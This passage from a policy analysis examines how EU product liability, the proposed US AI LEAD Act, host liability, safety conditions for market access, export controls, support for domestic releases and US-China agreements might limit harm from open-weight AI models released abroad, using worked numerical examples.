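The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it to the market, and the exemption normally covers non-profit organisations. A hobbyist's fine-tuned model would usually be exempt. But free supply can still be commercial, so the exemption might not cover a model that Alibaba publishes to attract cloud customers.

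Some open-weight models may not qualify as open source. The European Parliament and Council describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone run, change and redistribute it. Many developers publish weights without the training code, and some forbid certain uses. A court might also have to decide whether a file containing only weights is software, since the directive does not treat source code on its own, or the contents of other digital files, as a product.

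When a business builds exempt software into something it sells, that business, not the original developer, is liable for defects in the software. This is a sensible way to limit leakage, because the business's liability is the same whether the free model came from France or China. If the original developer is not exempt, a business that has compensated a victim can try to recover the money from that developer. This should be easier with a European company like Mistral than with a Chinese laboratory, which gives businesses a reason to choose models from developers they could recover money from.

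The directive still has only a limited effect on L because it leaves out much of the damage that misuse of AI would cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically certified psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. If ransomware shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital would not. Purely financial losses and invasions of privacy do not count by themselves, which excludes most fraud.

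A victim must also show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A third party's crime does not excuse the maker of a defective product, but it is unclear whether safeguards that a user can remove count as a defect. The directive lets courts presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

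The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and how hard it is to divide responsibility between the companies involved in an AI system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

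### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would let victims sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. Developers would also be strictly liable for a product that was unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The bill has no exemption for open-source or non-commercial developers.

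It would require a foreign developer to name an agent in the United States to receive court papers before making an AI system available there. The agent would have to be a permanent US resident, and the Attorney General would keep a public register of agents. A developer that didn't name an agent would be barred from deploying its system in the country, and the Attorney General could ask a court to block the deployment.

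Having an agent would save the months that the film studios expected to spend serving papers on MiniMax, but it would do little to help plaintiffs collect damages. In the earlier table of releasers, the Chinese laboratory with no American assets had a 0.5 chance of facing a court with jurisdiction over it and valid service, and expected damages of $1.5 million. Even if naming an agent raised that chance to 1, expected damages would only double to $3 million, far below the $20 million that the release was worth. An injunction would also do little to deter such a laboratory, and an anonymous uploader would never register an agent.

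The bill's rule for deployers could change L much more. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or others. If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. A court must dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer is in court and able to pay, unless the deployer misused the system or substantially altered it.

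Suppose an American company can use either an American model or a Chinese one that would earn it $2 million more, and each carries $3 million in expected damages. The developer bears those damages if the company uses the American model, but the company bears them itself if it uses the Chinese one, so it is $1 million better off choosing the American model. This is a stronger incentive than the carbon levy, which only equalises costs. However, it works only if American developers keep publishing models good enough to choose, which the same bill discourages.

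One such reason is how the bill treats altered models. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but this term excludes changes the developer authorised or could reasonably have anticipated. Anyone who publishes weights can anticipate that people will remove the safeguards, so an American open-weight developer could remain liable for the altered copies, which would increase X.

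As of June 2026, the bill had five sponsors and had seen no action since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. A broader bill from Senator Blackburn's office contains sections with matching titles on deployers and foreign agents, so the provisions could still become law as part of another bill.

### Making hosts and commercial users liable

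Gomes's proposal to hold commercial distributors liable and the deployer rule in the AI LEAD Act both rely on the fact that many people use foreign models through companies that U.S. courts can reach. For example, Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers. A California court can make Microsoft pay damages even though it cannot easily collect them from DeepSeek.

In the example where harm rose by 8, suppose 20 of the 32 units that moved run on American hosting services and the other 12 run on private hardware or services abroad. If liability leads the hosts to stop half of the 20 units, L falls from 0.8 to 0.55, and harm falls by 7 instead of rising. Hosts can stop use selectively by adding filters, watching for attacks and closing accounts.

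Host liability would also affect people who used foreign models before the developer rule. If 60 units of that existing use ran on American services, and better monitoring cut the harm from each unit by 0.2, total harm would fall by another 12. The leakage formula excludes this gain because it counts only changes caused by the developer rule. The gain may be the best reason for host liability, given how much of the world already uses Chinese models.

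The measure's coverage depends on which businesses count as hosts. A company that runs a model for customers can see their requests and refuse them. A cloud provider that rents out only processors may not know which model a customer is running, and inspecting the customer's work would undermine the privacy that made an open model attractive. A download site can remove a file but cannot see how people use it after downloading it. In the United States, it might also claim protection under Section 230, which generally shields websites from liability for what their users post.

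When people run a model on their own hardware, no one else sees how they use it. The developer is abroad, the download site is no longer involved, and the user is the only deployer. A criminal user is already liable in principle, but is hard to find and catch. Host liability therefore works best for the largest models, which few people can run without renting processors, and worst for small ones that fit on a laptop. Users can also get around host liability by sending requests to a service in a country that doesn't impose it.

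Attackers have more reason than ordinary customers to leave a monitored service, so the ten units of use that hosts stop may be mostly harmless. If each causes only 0.2 units of harm, stopping them prevents 2 units of harm, not 15. If each would also have prevented 0.3 units of harm, the measure would do more harm than good. A rule that rewards hosts for good monitoring would carry less of this risk than one that makes them pay for every misuse, because the cheapest way to avoid paying is to drop open models altogether.

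Hosts would also be held responsible for design choices they did not make. To show that a Chinese laboratory had tested its model carefully, an American host would need records that the laboratory might refuse to share. Large cloud companies could run their own tests or buy insurance, while smaller hosts might leave the market.

A bill that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced in October would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Someone in the United States who operates a Chinese agent could then be prosecuted or sued even if its developer could not be.

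### Safety conditions for the American market

The US government reviews the safety of leading AI models under a voluntary programme that apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign, led by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. He wants every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to have to comply with American safety protocols to gain access to the American market.

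Requiring models to meet a safety standard before they can be offered in the American market can lower both k and L. It lowers k if foreign laboratories make their models safer to keep American customers, much as Apple adopted the charging port Europe required on its phones worldwide. It lowers L if hosts stop offering models that fail the standard.

Whether a laboratory complies depends on how much the American market is worth to it. Suppose a release is worth $20 million to a Chinese laboratory and the required safety work costs $5 million. If $15 million of that value depends on American customers, the laboratory will do the work. If only $3 million does, it will release the model without the safety work. The laboratory might also offer a tested version to Americans and one made with less care to everyone else, just as steelmakers can sell cleaner steel to Europe and dirtier steel elsewhere.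 The dirtier steel stays out of Europe, but Americans could download either version of the model.

The other difficulty is that reviewers can hold back an American model before release, but a Chinese laboratory has no duty to wait for them. By the time a foreign model fails its review, people may have had the weights for weeks. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people ignore the law.

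Banning a model is more like banning child abuse images than banning guns, because model weights and images are files that anyone can copy, while someone has to make and transport each additional gun. Websites find known images by their digital fingerprints. With model weights, a simple fingerprint stops matching as soon as someone compresses or fine-tunes the file, and 10a Labs found thousands of such copies. A site could compare the weights themselves with those of a banned model, but that takes more work. Even then, the ban would do little about people who already had a copy or knew where to ask for one.

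Tests strict enough to fail many good models would do a lot of harm. American companies have built products on Chinese models, and defenders sometimes need those models, as Hugging Face did in July.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If it became law, it would replace any state rule that drove releases away, and it might block some of the foreign and anonymous models that substitute for domestic ones.

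The government has so far restricted market access more narrowly. According to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies in the autumn to remove DeepSeek products from their systems and stop buying them. The order may protect government data, but federal offices probably account for little misuse, and private customers could keep using the models.

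### Export controls on weights

Export controls work quickly on a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts. No developer could switch off a model this way after publishing its weights. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

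One such point is just before publication. A licence requirement there would act like very strict liability on American developers, because it would stop releases directly instead of making them expensive. It would raise X without changing L or k, as in the earlier example where every developer stopped publishing and harm rose by 20. A licence requirement makes more sense for a model that is well ahead of every open rival, especially while chip controls are slowing foreign laboratories.

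A US rule from January 2025 took roughly the opposite approach. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. A government that wanted to use export controls against leakage would have to decide whether it worried more about theft, which controls on closed weights guard against, or about losing users to foreign developers, which controls on open release may cause.

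### Free permits and support for domestic releases

Europe's older way to limit carbon leakage was to give exposed industries many of their permits free. Officials set the amount by multiplying a plant's output by a benchmark based on the cleanest tenth of European plants. Suppose a plant emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the benchmark is 1.5 tonnes and a permit costs €80. The plant pays for only half a tonne, or €40 per tonne of steel, instead of €160. It still saves €80 for every tonne of carbon dioxide it cuts, so it still has a reason to pollute less. It would lose the free permits if it moved production abroad.

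Free permits cost the public €120 in lost EU revenue on each tonne of that steel. They also keep most of the carbon cost out of the price, so buyers have less reason to cut their use of steel. The EU is phasing out free permits for the industries covered by the border levy.

The Manhattan Institute's proposal to support open releases in America resembles free permits in that companies get something valuable only if they keep supplying the domestic product. Leading laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour that would let them cooperate on security threats, such as Chinese theft and distillation of their models, without being sued as a cartel. The Manhattan Institute would have Congress grant it only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

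The protection covers antitrust claims but not tort claims by people injured through misuse. A laboratory that accepted the bargain would still have to pay if a court held it liable for its open model. The safe harbour would increase the private benefit of release (B) without changing expected damages (q × D), whereas free permits reduce the cost that causes leakage. The American company in the earlier example expected to gain $20 million from a release and pay $30 million in damages, so it would publish only if the safe harbour were worth more than $10 million to it.

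A closer counterpart would shield a developer from strict liability if its model had passed an independent evaluation, but leave it liable for carelessness. This would lower X and keep the incentive to take care, but some victims would go uncompensated. The proposed AI LEAD Act does not offer this shield, since a court could consider a developer's compliance with safety regulations and still find the product defective.

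The Manhattan brief attributes the popularity of Chinese models partly to irregular American releases, which leave software developers unable to plan around the next version. It also says that Chinese models win largely on price. Any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The same competition would lower the price of American open models, so regular releases could plausibly win back some customers.

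However, support can increase total open-model use instead of replacing Chinese models with American ones. Suppose it adds 30 units of American use, each causing 0.8 units of harm thanks to the evaluations. If 20 of those units replace foreign use that causes 1.5 units of harm each, the new use adds 24 units of harm and removes 30, so harm falls by 6. If only 10 replace foreign use, harm rises by 9. Harm falls only if more than about 53 per cent of the new American use replaces foreign use. Counting protective use would lower that threshold, since some of the new users are defenders.

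A subsidised American model better than every other open one would also make new attacks possible, and could raise the standard DeepSeek uses to judge its own releases. The proposed risk evaluations are meant to catch dangerous models, so the bargain depends on evaluators being free to fail a model even when its release is due. Requiring laboratories to publish only older models would be safer, but those might be too weak to draw users away from the best Chinese models.

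Hedlin's plan to spend tens of billions of dollars on American open models faces the same objection about total supply and would cost the public much more. The antitrust bargain would cost taxpayers less, but laboratories allowed to cooperate on security could also find it easier to coordinate prices or release dates.

### Agreements between governments

If other countries adopt the same rule, fewer developers are outside it and L falls, as in the carbon simulations. Fewer governments would have to agree for AI than for steel. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from the United States and China, so an agreement between those two could cover nearly all new models at the highest level of capability. It would not remove models already published, and developers in other countries could still build on those.

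The two governments could lower k without identical liability laws by agreeing to test models for a few severe dangers before anyone publishes the weights. Making each other's court judgments easier to enforce would raise the chance that a foreign developer has to pay. MacCarthy thinks cooperation is feasible on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control if the common interest is narrow and technical. He points out that the two countries' police already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres.

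The United States and China have both endorsed safe open models in general terms. On 23 July 2026, they and the other 19 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum issued a statement in Chengdu. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that the statement backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance" and respect for data protection and intellectual property. That phrase could support a testing requirement, but it doesn't specify a test or a consequence for failing one.

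Presidents Trump and Xi went further on AI in general when they met in Washington in September. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", their agreed term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The next exchange was due by November. The White House did not define an incident. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which leaves little room for a joint rule on releases.

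None of the published terms concerned open-weight models. The closest item was on the American agenda for the November talks, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. For open weights, such checks matter more than any later measure. But China's public summary did not list the subject, and by 17 November neither government had announced a date for the talks.

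The incident channel would also be harder to use for open models than for closed ones. A company that hosts its own model may notice an attack and trace it to an account. If someone in a third country runs Kimi on rented processors, Moonshot and the Chinese government might not know about it. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other of an incident. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information. For open models, that could mean sharing the results of dangerous-capability tests before release, which neither country would have to accept the jurisdiction of the other's courts to do.
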